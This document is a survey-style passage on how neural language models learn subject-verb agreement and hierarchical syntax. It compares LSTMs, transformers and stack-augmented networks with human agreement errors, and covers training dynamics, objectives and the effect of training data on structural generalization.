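The first large tests of agreement in neural networks used *LSTMs*, which read a sentence one word at a time and merge each new word into a running summary of what came before. Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg tested them in 2016 on sentences from Wikipedia, only about one in twenty of which had an attractor. A network trained specifically to predict the verb's number made errors on fewer than 1% of sentences, but the nearest-noun rule also gets most of these sentences right. The error rate rose on sentences with attractors, and it rose much more for a network trained only to predict the next word. Linzen and colleagues concluded that predicting words was not enough to learn agreement from ordinary text.

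Gulordava and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in 2018 with a better-trained LSTM. They replaced the content words of real sentences with random words of the same grammatical type, so that the network could not rely on meaning. In English, the network chose the right verb form in about 81% of the original sentences and 74% of the nonsense ones. Word associations had therefore helped, but the network kept most of its accuracy without them.

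That same year, Marvin and Linzen replaced natural text with sentences built from templates, which let them test each construction separately. Their LSTM language model scored 94% when the subject was next to the verb and 57% when a prepositional phrase came between them. People scored 96% and 85%. The 57% average by itself could reflect either guessing or the nearest-noun rule.

Transformers do much better on such sentences. In *Neural Networks as Cognitive Models of the Processing of Syntactic Constraints*, Arehalli and Linzen (2024) compared LSTMs with the smallest version of GPT-2, using materials from a 1992 experiment by Bock and Cutting. When there was an attractor, the LSTMs routinely gave the wrong verb more than half of the probability. GPT-2's average error rate was between 1.2% and 7.7% in every condition, no higher than people's. Pythia-1b also did well under the stricter scoring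 of Yao and colleagues.

### People and models on the same sentences

Low error rates do not show that a model makes the same kinds of errors as people. To compare the two, Arehalli and Linzen treated the model's probabilities as if the model were a speaker who had to say either "is" or "are". For a singular subject,

error rate = p(are) / [p(is) + p(are)].

They applied this to the three-noun sentences of Franck, Vigliocco and Nicol. In people, the middle noun interferes more than the last noun, which is next to the verb. The LSTMs showed the reverse pattern, with regression effects of 0.79 for the last noun and 0.29 for the middle noun. GPT-2 showed the human pattern, with effects of 0.10 for the last noun and 0.41 for the middle noun. Its error rates also covered almost the same range as people's, about 2% to 9%.

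GPT-2 also had more parameters and far more training text than the LSTMs, so the transformer design may not explain the difference. Arehalli and Linzen tested whether explicit grammatical training would help the LSTMs by training some of them to label each word with a tag describing how it combines with its neighbors, which requires a good deal of information about sentence structure. The networks learned the task fairly well, but the last noun still interfered more than the middle one.

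GPT-2's agreement errors did not always match people's. In Bock and Cutting's experiment, a plural noun interfered with agreement more in a prepositional phrase ("The editor of the history books") than in a relative clause ("The editor who rejected the books"). GPT-2 showed no such difference, and neither did LSTMs trained on 80 million words of Wikipedia. LSTMs trained on a million words of newspaper text showed the reverse of the human pattern. Some of what looks like a model's grammatical strategy may therefore come from its training text.

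Arehalli and Linzen also used phrases joined by "or", such as "the boy or the girls" and "the boys or the girl". On many analyses, the two nouns are equally high in the tree, so only their order differs. People and all the models chose a plural verb more often when the plural noun came last, though the effect was much larger in people. English has no settled rule for these phrases, so neither verb counts as an error. But the result means that people who otherwise follow sentence structure can still prefer the nearer noun, as models do.

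#### Moving the attractor

Zacharopoulos, Desbordes and Sablé-Meyer (2023), in *Assessing the influence of attractor-verb distance on grammatical agreement*, changed the attractor's distance from the verb without changing the length of the sentence:

- The writer who knows the happy young journalists climbs.
- The writer who knows the journalists the most climbs.

They asked people to judge whether sentences like these were grammatical, and analyzed the answers of 34 participants. They also tested two transformers: GPT-Neo, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters, and a version of T5 trained to correct grammar. Both models fell close to chance when the attractor was next to the verb, but people did not.

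Unexpectedly, when the two nouns differed in number, people made about as many errors with a near attractor as with a far one. A nearby noun did reduce errors when both nouns had the same number. In the ungrammatical "The writers who like the happy young editors cries", the words "editors cries" sound wrong together, which probably made the error easier to notice. T5 was at chance on sentences like "The writers who like the happy young editor cries", which lack this cue because "editor cries" sounds fine.

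Neither model's result is clear evidence of the nearest-noun rule. Strictly applied, that rule would reject the correct sentence "The writer who knows the happy young journalists climbs", but T5 was better than people at accepting grammatical sentences, and its weakness was accepting ungrammatical ones. GPT-Neo's result is harder to interpret because the nouns matched in number in half of the sentences, so its average could come from either guessing or the nearest-noun rule.

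GPT-Neo's poor score is surprising because GPT-2, which is about a tenth of its size, made few errors with attractors in relative clauses. The choice of sentences may partly explain the difference. Zacharopoulos and colleagues used the GPT model itself to select sentences, keeping only those whose *perplexity*, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, was between the median and two standard deviations above it. This removed the half that the model predicted best. The verbs also differed. Arehalli and Linzen compared only "is" and "are", which are very common and suit almost any subject, whereas "climbs" and "cries" are rarer.

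#### Nouns that look like subjects

Attraction can also depend on the form of the interfering noun. Two grammatical forms are *syncretic* when they look the same. The German article "die" can introduce a plural subject or a plural object, but "den" cannot introduce a plural subject. German speakers make more agreement errors after a plural noun with "die" than after one with "den". One explanation is that the verb triggers a memory search for a plural noun that could be a subject, and a noun with "die" fits that description better.

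*Quantifying the cross-linguistic effects of syncretism on agreement attraction* (Turk and Neu, 2026) tests for this effect in small GPT-style models of four languages. It uses ungrammatical sentences with a singular subject and a plural verb, and measures how much the verb's *surprisal*, the negative log of its probability, changes when another noun is plural instead of singular. A larger drop in surprisal means more interference from that noun.

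| Language | Change with syncretic form | Change with distinct form | Does syncretism affect people's errors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | −2.01 | −0.54 | yes |
| German | −0.60 | −0.66 | yes |
| Russian | −0.54 | −0.04 | yes |
| Turkish | −0.59 | −0.69 | no |

Turk and Neu count English, German and Turkish as matches with human behavior. The German model showed attraction, but about equally with syncretic and distinct forms, so it lacked the effect of syncretism. The Turkish estimates are too uncertain to support much of a conclusion. The English difference is large, but the nearest-noun rule also predicts it. The sentences began with phrases like "The statue in the elf's garden", and the syncretic noun was "gardens", which is next to the verb, while the distinct one was "elves'".

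Russian provides a better test because both kinds of noun were directly before the verb. The plural noun interfered much less when its form could not belong to a subject. A rule that used only the number of the nearest noun would treat both kinds alike, but the sentences also differed in their nouns and prepositions. Some Russian nouns have a singular form identical to their plural subject form, and Russian speakers produce more plural verbs after these singulars than after the real plurals of the same nouns. The model showed this reversal only weakly.

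### Interference is not a nearest-noun rule

The comparison with people shows that a model can make more errors with an attractor present without relying on the nearest noun, although researchers sometimes conclude otherwise. The nearest-noun rule ignores the subject's number, so it would produce the wrong verb every time the attractor and the subject differ in number. GPT-2's highest error rate on Bock and Cutting's sentences was 7.7%, or odds of about 12 to 1 in favor of the correct verb. The attractor weakened GPT-2's preference for the correct verb, but that preference still depended mainly on the subject. In the factorial design described earlier, this would appear as a small coefficient for the nearest noun and a large one for the subject's head.

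Both leading explanations of agreement attraction in people assume that people represent sentence structure. In one, the wrong noun's singular or plural feature passes up the syntax tree to the whole subject phrase. In the other, the verb triggers a search for a noun with certain properties, including its grammatical position, and the search sometimes retrieves a noun that has only some of them. A transformer could make errors for a similar reason. An attention head that identifies the subject may give some weight to a noun that only partly resembles one. Ryu and Lewis proposed this parallel in 2021 and found that attention in GPT-2 resembled the interference in people's reading times.

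A model could show graded interference by averaging several shortcuts, so graded interference is not evidence of a structural rule. Suppose a model gave the first noun a weight of 3 and the nearest noun a weight of 1. It would choose the right verb for "The guard near the doctors", but with less confidence than for "The guard near the doctor". A model with a slightly unreliable structural rule would do the same.

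The three-noun sentences rule out a mixture of the first-noun and nearest-noun rules for GPT-2. In "The threat to the presidents of the company", that mixture would give "presidents" no weight, because it is neither the first noun nor the nearest to the verb. Yet "presidents" interfered with agreement more than the last noun did. A different mixture, in which each noun has less weight than the one before it, would produce the right order. The three-noun sentences can't rule this out because they all begin with their subject, and the test requires sentences where the subject is not the first noun.

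### The dispute over nested sentences

Sentences with a clause inside another clause pose a harder problem, because a model has to keep track of two subjects at once. In "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are red", a relative clause separates "keys" from "are". Linguists call this *center embedding*. The inner verb, "holds", belongs to "man", and the outer verb, "are", belongs to "keys". The three rules make these predictions:

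| Beginning of the sentence | Next verb | Structural rule | Nearest-noun rule | First-noun rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The keys that the man __ | inner | singular | singular | plural |
| The keys that the man near the cabinets __ | inner | singular | plural | plural |
| The keys that the man near the cabinet holds __ | outer | plural | singular | plural |

In 2022 Lakretz and colleagues tested several transformers on nested sentences. The models were almost perfect on the inner verb when it came right after its subject, as in the first row. When three words such as "near the cabinets" separated the two, the models fell below chance. People find these sentences hard too, but the researchers argued that the models' failure was much more severe and was evidence against the idea that transformers process nested structure as people do.

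The nearest-noun rule predicts this drop, because it gives the right verb in the first row and the wrong one in the second. The first-noun rule would already fail in the first row. But a model with a structural rule could also fail in the second row if the plural nouns "keys" and "cabinets" together outweighed "man", since plural nouns interfere most. The outer verb helps to decide between these explanations, because the nearest-noun rule predicts the wrong verb in the third row. The outer verb does not separate the structural rule from the first-noun rule, so a model needs to get both verbs right.

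Lampinen objected in 2024 that the comparison with people was unfair because the human participants had received instructions and practice before the test, while the models saw each sentence with no preparation. Giving the large model Chinchilla a short prompt with a few example sentences removed much of the difference from people, even on difficult nested sentences. A reanalysis of the human data also suggested that people might have been close to chance on the hardest sentences at first.

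A prompt does not change a model's parameters, so Chinchilla must already have had some way of choosing these verbs correctly, even if it did not use it by default. The examples in the prompt could have made the model apply a structural rule more reliably, or switched it to a different shortcut that suits nested sentences. The second explanation is less likely because Lampinen found that prompts also worked when their examples differed in structure from the test sentences. The disagreement persists partly because one side asks what a model does with ordinary text, while the other asks what it can do under conditions like those of a human experiment. In *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, Michaelov and Arnett cite Lampinen's study for the opposite point, that even large models often fail on harder grammatical tasks.

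### How the errors change during training

A model that makes few agreement errors at the end of training may have followed the nearest noun at an earlier stage. Michaelov and Arnett looked for such stages in the smaller Pythia models, which have 14 million to 410 million parameters. They used ten versions of each size, called *seeds*, which started from different random parameters and received the training text in different orders. A pattern that appears in all ten is unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

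Michaelov and Arnett used sentences that began with phrases such as "The athlete" and "The athlete near the bikes", in all combinations of singular and plural. Some came from Bock and Cutting's experiment and others from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models. At many points during training, they checked whether each model gave the correct verb a higher probability than the incorrect one, and calculated accuracy separately for each of the six combinations.

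For "is" and "are", the models went through three phases. At first they almost always preferred "is", whatever the subject. "Is" is the more frequent word, with about 2.06 billion occurrences in the training text against 0.82 billion for "are". Between roughly steps 128 and 512 of training, the models became sensitive to the noun just before the verb. After that, accuracy rose in all conditions until training ended. The table gives the results that the first two phases would produce if the models followed each simple rule perfectly:

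| Beginning of the sentence | Correct verb | Always "is" | Agree with the preceding noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| The athlete __ | is | right | right |
| The athletes __ | are | wrong | right |
| The athlete near the bike __ | is | right | right |
| The athletes near the bikes __ | are | wrong | right |
| The athlete near the bikes __ | is | right | wrong |
| The athletes near the bike __ | are | wrong | wrong |
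| Average | | 50% | 67% |

Between these two idealized phases, the answers improve in two of the six rows and get worse in one, so the average rises by only 17 percentage points. The real models changed in the same directions. Accuracy rose sharply on "The athletes" and "The athletes near the bikes" and fell sharply on "The athlete near the bikes", which the models had been getting right only because they always chose "is". The average over all conditions hardly moved until steps 256 to 512, and then rose in what looked like a single gradual improvement. Michaelov and Arnett borrow the term *hidden breakthroughs* for sudden changes that an average conceals.

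Other verbs went through the same phases with singular and plural reversed. "Know" occurs about 131 million times in the training text and "knows" only 11 million, partly because "know" is also the form used in "to know" and "I know". The models therefore preferred the plural form at first, and they later got worse on the sentence with a plural subject and a singular attractor. This is good evidence that the early preference came from word frequency. A general bias toward singular verbs, like the one Yao and colleagues observed early in training, would have produced the same preference for every verb.

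How a verb was split into tokens also mattered. Some singular forms, such as "admires", consist of two tokens, while the plural "admire" is one. For these verbs, the second phase came later and the attractor had less effect. Michaelov and Arnett suggest an explanation based on earlier findings that models learn token frequencies first, then which tokens follow one another, then patterns of three or more tokens. A model can match a one-token verb to the noun before it using only the previous token, but to predict the ending of "admires", it has to use the noun two tokens back, before the first part of the verb.

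Two-token verbs also create a scoring problem. The log probability of "admires" is the sum of the log probabilities of its two tokens. If these are −9.4 and −0.2, the total is −9.6, so the one-token "admire" scores higher at −9.0. Some researchers divide by the number of tokens so that longer words are not at a disadvantage, but this raises "admires" to −4.8, well above "admire". The second token is usually easy to predict once the first is known, so averaging favors the longer word too much. When Michaelov and Arnett scored their models this way, the singular form scored higher in every condition after the early part of training, regardless of the subject.

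The smaller models were less stable, the patterns differed somewhat between seeds, and a few verbs did not follow them. For example, the preference for "stimulate" over "stimulates" was weaker than for other verbs, and "stimulate" is only about twice as frequent as "stimulates". Michaelov and Arnett describe the study as exploratory and leave open whether the models in the second phase were using statistics about pairs of words or a more general ability to use nearby context. They point out that such local patterns may be more than a flaw in the test, because subjects are usually close to their verbs and a model that relied on nearby words would produce grammatical text most of the time.

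The middle phase is the clearest case in this literature of a language model behaving as the nearest-noun rule predicts. The model even lost accuracy on sentences it had previously got right. Accuracy eventually improved even with a mismatched attractor, which the nearest-noun rule cannot explain. But every test sentence began with its subject, so the final phase fits the first-noun rule as well as the structural one.

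## Networks trained from scratch on ambiguous sentences

The Pythia models learned from ordinary text, which contains many sentences that contradict the nearest-noun rule. Their later improvement could come from those sentences, from a tendency to learn structural rules from almost any text, or both. To measure the tendency on its own, researchers train small networks from scratch on ambiguous data, where a structural rule and a linear rule both fit every example, and then test them on disambiguating sentences. The answers depend on the network's *inductive bias*, its tendency to choose one generalization over others that fit the same data.

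### Two tasks

In *question formation*, the network receives a statement followed by a marker, and outputs either the same statement or the matching question. The training questions come from statements like these:

- My walrus does move. (Does my walrus move?)
- My walrus does move the dogs that do wait. (Does my walrus move the dogs that do wait?)

In both statements, the main clause's auxiliary is the first auxiliary, so the structural rule and the linear rule "move the first auxiliary" give the same question. The second statement rules out a rule that moves the last auxiliary. The test uses statements with a relative clause inside the subject, such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move".

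- Structural rule: the subject is "my unicorn who doesn't sing", so the main verb is "move" and its auxiliary is "does". The question is "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?"
- Linear rule: the first auxiliary from the left is "doesn't". The question is "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

A network might fail this test only because it was never trained on relative clauses inside subjects. The training data therefore include statements with such clauses, but always with the marker for copying. In experiments described later in this section, Ahuja and colleagues removed all the copying examples, and generalization accuracy on questions dropped sharply.

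In *tense reinflection*, the network changes a past-tense sentence to the present. Past-tense verbs don't show number, so the network must choose the verb's form based on the nouns. For "My newt near the elephants ran", the structural rule gives "runs", to match "newt", the head of the subject, while the nearest-noun rule gives "run", to match "elephants". The two rules give the same answer on every training example.

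Generalization accuracy is the percentage of test sentences on which the network's answer matches the structural rule. Researchers score the main verb for tense, but usually only the first word for questions, because networks often garble the rest of the question. A network that always follows the linear rule scores 0%, and one that picks between the two answers at random scores about 50%. Researchers use a separate test on new ambiguous sentences to check that the network has learned the task.

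### Recurrent networks and trees

The first large experiment of this kind, in *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus* (McCoy, Frank and Linzen, 2018), covered only questions. It used pairs of recurrent networks, which read one word at a time as LSTMs do. The *encoder* read the statement, and the *decoder* produced the output. The six designs used three types of recurrent unit, each with and without an attention mechanism that let the decoder use the encoder's intermediate states. McCoy and colleagues trained 100 copies of each design, with different random starting parameters, on each of two artificial fragments of English.

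Only the *gated recurrent unit* (GRU) with attention strongly preferred the main clause's auxiliary. The GRU without attention moved the first auxiliary nearly every time. Networks of the same design could also differ greatly between training runs. Most LSTMs with attention followed the linear rule, but one followed the structural rule almost perfectly, so a single training run is weak evidence about a design.

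The GRUs without attention and the LSTMs mostly made the mistake of moving the first auxiliary instead of the main one. A probe could still identify the main auxiliary from the encoder's final state, so these networks had information about which auxiliary was the right one.

First-word accuracy also overstated the success of the GRUs with attention, because a network can choose the right first word without carrying out the structural rule. The correct question for "His newt who can giggle could swim" is "Could his newt who can giggle swim?" The GRUs with attention moved the right auxiliary to the front and deleted it from its old position in only 3% of their outputs. In 21%, they put the right auxiliary at the front but deleted nothing, an error that English-speaking children also make. In another 24%, they put the right auxiliary at the front but deleted the other one, giving "Could his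 newt who giggle could swim?" Crain and Nakayama never observed that error in children.

In 2020, McCoy and colleagues added the tense task to test whether networks that preferred the structural rule for questions preferred structural rules in general. Two of their sequential designs preferred the structural rule for questions, with median accuracies of 78% and 64% across 100 copies. On tense, every sequential design that learned the task scored 4% or less, so the preference those two designs showed for questions did not carry over to agreement.

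The exception was a network built around syntax trees. McCoy and colleagues gave it the correct tree for each sentence. Its encoder followed the tree upward, combining words into phrases and phrases into larger phrases, and its decoder worked back down a tree to produce the output. This network scored 99% on questions and 94% on tense. It also produced 69% of the test questions without error, while every other network was close to zero. Another design, meant to form an implicit tree without being given one, scored 5% on both tasks.

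The tree-based network differed from the others in both its tree-shaped computation and its information about the correct trees. McCoy and colleagues tested each separately. They gave a sequential GRU the correct structure as brackets in the text, and gave the tree-based network trees of one fixed shape, in which each word combines with everything after it.

| Network | Structure supplied | Questions | Tense |
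|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | none | 1% | 4% |
| Sequential | correct brackets in the text | 35% | 0% |
| Tree-based | same shape for every sentence | 5% | 7% |
| Tree-based | correct trees | 99% | 94% |

Neither ingredient was enough alone. The tree-based network could also learn a linear rule. When McCoy and colleagues replaced the ambiguous data with data that clearly supported one rule, both kinds of network learned whichever rule the data supported. Both reached 100% accuracy on questions, while on tense the sequential network reached 91% and the tree-based one 99%. The correct trees therefore biased the network toward the structural rule without forcing the network to adopt it. McCoy and colleagues concluded that a learner may need built-in syntactic structure to generalize as people do, at least when it learns from text alone.

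### Transformers and longer training

Transformers were doing well on grammar tests by then, but they had learned from huge amounts of text. In *Transformers Generalize Linearly*, Petty and Frank (2021) tested small transformers on the same tasks. They used three-layer networks and stopped training once performance on ambiguous sentences no longer improved. Over ten runs, the median first-word accuracy on questions was 0.03%, lower than for any of the recurrent networks they were compared with, and results varied little between runs. The transformers also followed the nearest-noun rule on the tense task.

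Petty and Frank added two tasks. In the first, networks had to negate sentences such as "Because the cat will swim the bird will sing", where "not" belongs in the second clause. The main clause always came first in the training examples of negation, and on the test sentences all the networks nearly always put "not" in the first clause. In the second task, networks had to translate sentences into logical notation. In "The boy by the king sees himself", "himself" is the boy, but the transformers overwhelmingly chose the king, the nearest noun. Their training data included sentences with subjects like "the boy by the king", but never with "himself". Those examples showed that the boy does the seeing, but the transformers did not extend this to the meaning of "himself".

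Two years later, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) reported the opposite result in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*. They trained standard transformers on McCoy and colleagues' data for 300,000 steps, continuing long after accuracy on ambiguous sentences had leveled off. When earlier researchers would have stopped, average generalization accuracy was below 40% on questions and below 50% on tense. By the end, it had risen to roughly 90% and 80% for the best network depths, and some runs were almost perfect. Training error had been flat since about step 10,000, so the networks were changing rules without fitting the training examples any better.

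Murty and colleagues call this *structural grokking*. *Grokking* generally means that a network starts to succeed on new kinds of examples long after it has mastered its training examples. They also tested networks with two to ten layers, with ten runs at each depth, and counted the runs that eventually passed 80%. Most runs at intermediate depths succeeded, while very shallow and very deep networks succeeded rarely or never. Murty and colleagues suggest that earlier studies missed the effect partly because they stopped training too soon and partly because their networks had either one to three layers or twelve.

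#### Measuring how tree-like a computation is

A change in the answers does not show that the computation has changed to match. To examine the computation, Murty and colleagues used a measure from an earlier paper of theirs, *Characterizing Intrinsic Compositionality in Transformers with Tree Projections* (Murty, Sharma and colleagues, 2022). It relies on a property of any computation that builds a sentence from the bottom of a tree upward: the result for a phrase depends only on the words in that phrase. The procedure is as follows:

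1. Run the network on the whole sentence and add up the final vectors of the words in a phrase.
2. Run it again with attention restricted so that those words draw information only from one another, and add up their vectors again.
3. Compute the distance between the two sums, as one minus their cosine similarity. A small distance means that the rest of the sentence hardly affected the phrase.
4. Repeat this for every sequence of neighboring words, and search for the tree whose phrases have the smallest total distance.

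The score compares this best tree with trees chosen at random:

tree score = average total distance for random trees − total distance for the best tree.

"The guard sleeps" has two possible trees, because "guard" can combine first with "the" or with "sleeps". Suppose the distance is 0.1 for "the guard" and 0.5 for "guard sleeps". Single words and the whole sentence belong to both trees, so they do not affect the score. The best tree contains "the guard", the average for a random tree is 0.3, and the score is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. A network that ignored context completely would have a distance of zero for every phrase and would seem to fit any tree perfectly, but the subtraction would give it a score of 0.

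The measure does not require researchers to specify the correct trees in advance. They can compare the best tree with the linguists' tree afterward.

In the 2023 experiments, the depth that generalized best also had the highest tree score, meaning that its computation followed a tree most closely. Two other properties that researchers had linked to grokking, parameter size and how narrowly attention is focused, grew at every depth and did not predict success. The comparison with linguists' trees was less informative because the best-fitting trees came close to the correct ones in all the networks, including those that never adopted the structural rule. The link between tree score and generalization is a correlation across a few depths, and the score covers the whole sentence, so it does not show that a network uses the tree to choose an auxiliary or a verb.

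### The training objective

Murty and colleagues had changed more than the length of training. Petty and Frank had trained encoder-decoder networks to produce an output from an input, whereas Murty and colleagues trained language models, which predict every word of both. Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, tested whether this difference mattered by comparing five training objectives:

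- *Language modeling*: predict each token of the statement, the marker and the question from the tokens before it.
- *Sequence-to-sequence*: an encoder reads the statement and a decoder predicts the question.
- *Prefix language modeling*: a single network reads everything, as in language modeling, but training scores only its predictions for the question.
- *Classification*: choose the first word of the question from the four possible auxiliaries.
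- *Cloze completion*: fill in blanks wherever an auxiliary could appear in the question.

For "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait", the statement and marker take up 11 tokens and the question another 10. If sᵢ is the i-th token, language modeling minimizes

−[log p(s₁) + log p(s₂ | s₁) + … + log p(s₂₁ | s₁, …, s₂₀)].

The sequence-to-sequence and prefix objectives keep only the last ten terms, s₁₂ to s₂₁, so they never penalize the network for failing to predict the statement.

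Three of the five tasks were English questions, German questions and tense. The fourth was turning active sentences into passive ones, where the structural rule moves the object to the front and the linear rule moves the second noun. The passive of "Her yak by her zebras amused her newt" therefore begins with "her newt" under the structural rule and "her zebras" under the linear rule. The fifth, *simple agreement*, gave the network the beginning of a present-tense sentence and compared the probabilities it assigned to the two verb forms.

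Nearly every combination of objective and task reached about 100% on new ambiguous sentences. On disambiguating sentences, only language modeling did well across all five tasks. It averaged about 75% over five runs on both English questions and tense. On every task, some runs reached 100% and others scored lower, so the 75% average doesn't mean that a typical network applies the structural rule three times out of four. The only other perfect runs in the main comparison came from sequence-to-sequence training on tense and prefix language modeling on passives.

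Ahuja and colleagues then varied the number of layers, the number of attention heads and the size of the vectors for the four weaker objectives. On English questions, a 12-layer prefix language model did best, averaging 60% over five runs, three of which were perfect. On German questions and passives, some prefix language models matched ordinary language modeling. Predicting the input as well as the output seems to help, but it is not always necessary.

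The training objective also mattered for recurrent networks. GRUs trained as language models followed the structural rule for questions, while those trained sequence-to-sequence did not. That weakens the conclusion that a network needs built-in trees, because McCoy and colleagues had used sequence-to-sequence training throughout. Ahuja and colleagues' explanation is that a structural grammar can be the simpler description when a network has to predict whole sentences. But training on unlabeled text does not always have this effect. In their 2022 paper, Murty and colleagues trained small transformers to fill in randomly masked words, and the best-fitting trees came no closer to the correct ones during training.

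### Other rules that pass the tests

The sequence-to-sequence transformers did almost as well on tense as the language models, which made Ahuja and colleagues suspicious. In the tense data, the subject's head is always the first noun in the sentence, so a network could score 100% with the first-noun rule.

Ahuja and colleagues found that the tree score rose during training in the language model but stayed low in the sequence-to-sequence network. They also trained probes to read each word's grammatical category, such as "singular noun", from the final layer. The probes were right 99% of the time for the language model and 50% for the sequence-to-sequence network. They took this as a sign that the sequence-to-sequence network might not have learned the structural rule.

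The evidence is indirect. A network using a first-noun rule must also identify which word is a noun and whether it is singular, so a poor probe result does not favor that rule in particular. Sentences such as "At the office, the guards…", where the subject is not the first noun, would test the rule more directly.

For simple agreement, Ahuja and colleagues ran a stricter test that counted a sentence as correct only if the network chose the right form for every verb. In "My zebra that the yaks see swims", the first-noun rule would wrongly give "sees" for the inner verb. That rule scores 33% on this test, and the language models scored well above that. A mixed rule that used the nearest noun inside a relative clause and the first noun elsewhere would still pass, but it would need some way to tell where the clause ends.

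The problem makes high scores on the tense task harder to interpret than low ones. The first-noun rule would score 100%, so the near-zero scores of McCoy and colleagues' sequential networks and Petty and Frank's transformers remain good evidence for the nearest-noun rule. The 80% that Murty and colleagues reported could come from either the first-noun rule or the structural one. The tree-based network's 94% could too, but the first-noun rule is less likely there because the network's score fell to 7% when it received the wrong trees, even though the nouns stayed in the same order.

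A perfect score on McCoy and colleagues' test questions also excludes the first-auxiliary rule, but not every rule about word order. For example, a rule could skip the first auxiliary after each "who" or "that" and move the first one that remains. This rule fits the training data and turns "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into the correct question. It would fail on "My unicorn who the dogs that do wait don't like does move", where it would skip "do" and move "don't" instead of "does". But McCoy and colleagues never placed one relative clause inside another, and later researchers built on the same design.

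### Networks with a stack

Murty and colleagues had to train their networks for a long time, and someone had to supply the trees for the tree-based network. DuSell and Cotterell (2025), in *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, tried to avoid both requirements by adding a *stack*, a memory that gives access only to the most recently added item. Stacks suit sentences with nested clauses. A program reading "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" could add an entry for "unicorn", add another for the relative clause at "who", and remove the second entry after "sing". The entry for "unicorn" would then be on top again when the program reached "does".

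A network can learn to use a stack only if small changes in its parameters produce small changes in the stack's contents, so DuSell and Cotterell used two gradual versions. A *superposition stack* blends the results of adding an item, removing one and doing nothing. If the network gives these actions weights of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, then

new top = 0.7 × new item + 0.1 × old second item + 0.2 × old top.

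A *nondeterministic stack* tracks many possible sequences of actions and gives each a weight, as a reader might keep several analyses of an unfinished sentence in mind. Each kind of stack replaced ordinary attention in one or two layers of a five-layer transformer with about 200,000 parameters. DuSell and Cotterell trained all the networks as language models and stopped training when performance on ambiguous sentences no longer improved.

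They measured how often the network would give the structural answer if it chose words according to their probabilities, rather than checking only its top answer. The table shows averages over five runs for the key word in each task: the first word of a question, the noun moved to the front of a passive, or the main verb. DuSell and Cotterell ran the tense task in two versions, one with a form of "do" before each verb and one without. The last row gives approximate results for Ahuja and colleagues' language models, which were much larger and trained for much longer.

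| Transformer | English questions | German questions | Passives | Tense with "do" | Tense without "do" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stack | 65% | 87% | 53% | 15% | 9% |
| One superposition stack | 33% | 100% | 57% | 37% | 5% |
| Two superposition stacks | 70% | 100% | 76% | 13% | 6% |
| One nondeterministic stack | 73% | 100% | 61% | 48% | 6% |
| Two nondeterministic stacks | 86% | 98% | 57% | 17% | 10% |
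| No stack, longer training | 75% | 95% | 100% | not tested | 75% |

Stacks helped on some tasks, but adding a second stack could improve one result and worsen another. Many of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. On English questions, the standard deviation was 25 percentage points for the transformer without a stack and 15 for the one with a single nondeterministic stack, so their averages of 65% and 73% are hard to tell apart.

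Complete questions gave a clearer result. The transformer with one nondeterministic stack produced the complete structural question 32% of the time, compared with 0.5% for the plain transformer, which has no stack. The first word alone can be misleading. The plain transformer usually began with the auxiliary that the structural rule predicts, but its complete questions matched the linear rule 11% of the time, far more often than the structural rule.

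None of the transformers in DuSell and Cotterell's experiments preferred the structural rule on tense. The transformer with a single nondeterministic stack came closest, giving the structural answer 48% of the time and the nearest-noun answer 52% when the sentences contained "do". Without "do", every design gave the structural answer at most 10% of the time. Stacks also did little to help simple recurrent networks and LSTMs, most of which failed even on new ambiguous sentences. DuSell and Cotterell suggest that the fixed-size state of these networks could not hold enough of the input to copy it.

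### From small networks to large language models

These experiments measure which rule a whole training setup tends to produce. The same architecture can follow opposite rules depending on its depth, training objective, training length and random starting point, so the claims "transformers generalize linearly" and "transformers generalize structurally" both need qualification. A structural result does show that a network can reach structural answers without built-in trees or training examples that directly contradict the linear rule. That is relevant to Chomsky's argument about children, although an artificial language with a few dozen words lacks most of what a child hears and sees.

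Large pretrained models differ from these networks mainly in that their training text is not ambiguous. About one in twenty of the Wikipedia sentences that Linzen and colleagues collected had an attractor, so a large body of text contains a great many disambiguating sentences. Such sentences can override a linear preference. When McCoy and colleagues trained a sequential GRU on the tense task alone, it scored 4%. Its accuracy rose to 99% when they added auxiliaries to the tense sentences and also trained it on questions, with data that included sentences like "My zebras by the yak do read". A large model could likewise have learned the structural rule despite a linear preference, and Petty and Frank attributed the success of transformers on grammatical tests mainly to their training data.

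The networks are also smaller than large language models and are trained on the same text more times. Ahuja and colleagues' transformers had 12 to 25 million parameters and went through the same training examples at least 24 times. Structural grokking depends on this kind of repetition, so it might not occur in a model trained on most of its text only once or a few times.

Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, applied the method under more realistic conditions. They trained networks with the smallest GPT-2 architecture on Wikipedia text, after removing deeply nested sentences and sentences in which another noun phrase separated the subject from its verb. Training had two stages of 50 million tokens each. English models trained only on this filtered text chose the correct verb in 56% of a set of agreement pairs, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy rose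 to 61% when half of the first stage consisted of the kinds of sentences the filter had removed.

An average of 56% is little evidence of a structural preference, but it does not establish a linear rule either, for the same reasons that averages were uninformative in earlier tests. The five-point gain may understate the effect of the added sentences, because the second stage contained none of them. Still, the gain shows that the choice of training sentences affects the outcome even when the architecture and objective stay the same. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) notes that earlier studies credited structural generalization to the architecture or the objective, and examines the data instead.

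## How training data shape which rule is learned

Ahuja and colleagues found that networks do much worse on disambiguating questions when their training data lack the examples that only require copying a statement. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis studied which of the copied statements matter. They changed only the training sentences, keeping the transformer, the language modeling objective and the length of training the same.

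### Clauses between a subject and its verb

They compared two kinds of statement:

- Right-branching: "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait." The extra clause comes at the end.
- Center-embedded: "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move." The extra clause separates the subject from its verb.

In the right-branching statements, the main auxiliary comes right after the subject noun, so a network can predict it from the previous word. In the center-embedded ones, the network has to keep track of "unicorn" across a clause that contains a second verb and varies in length.

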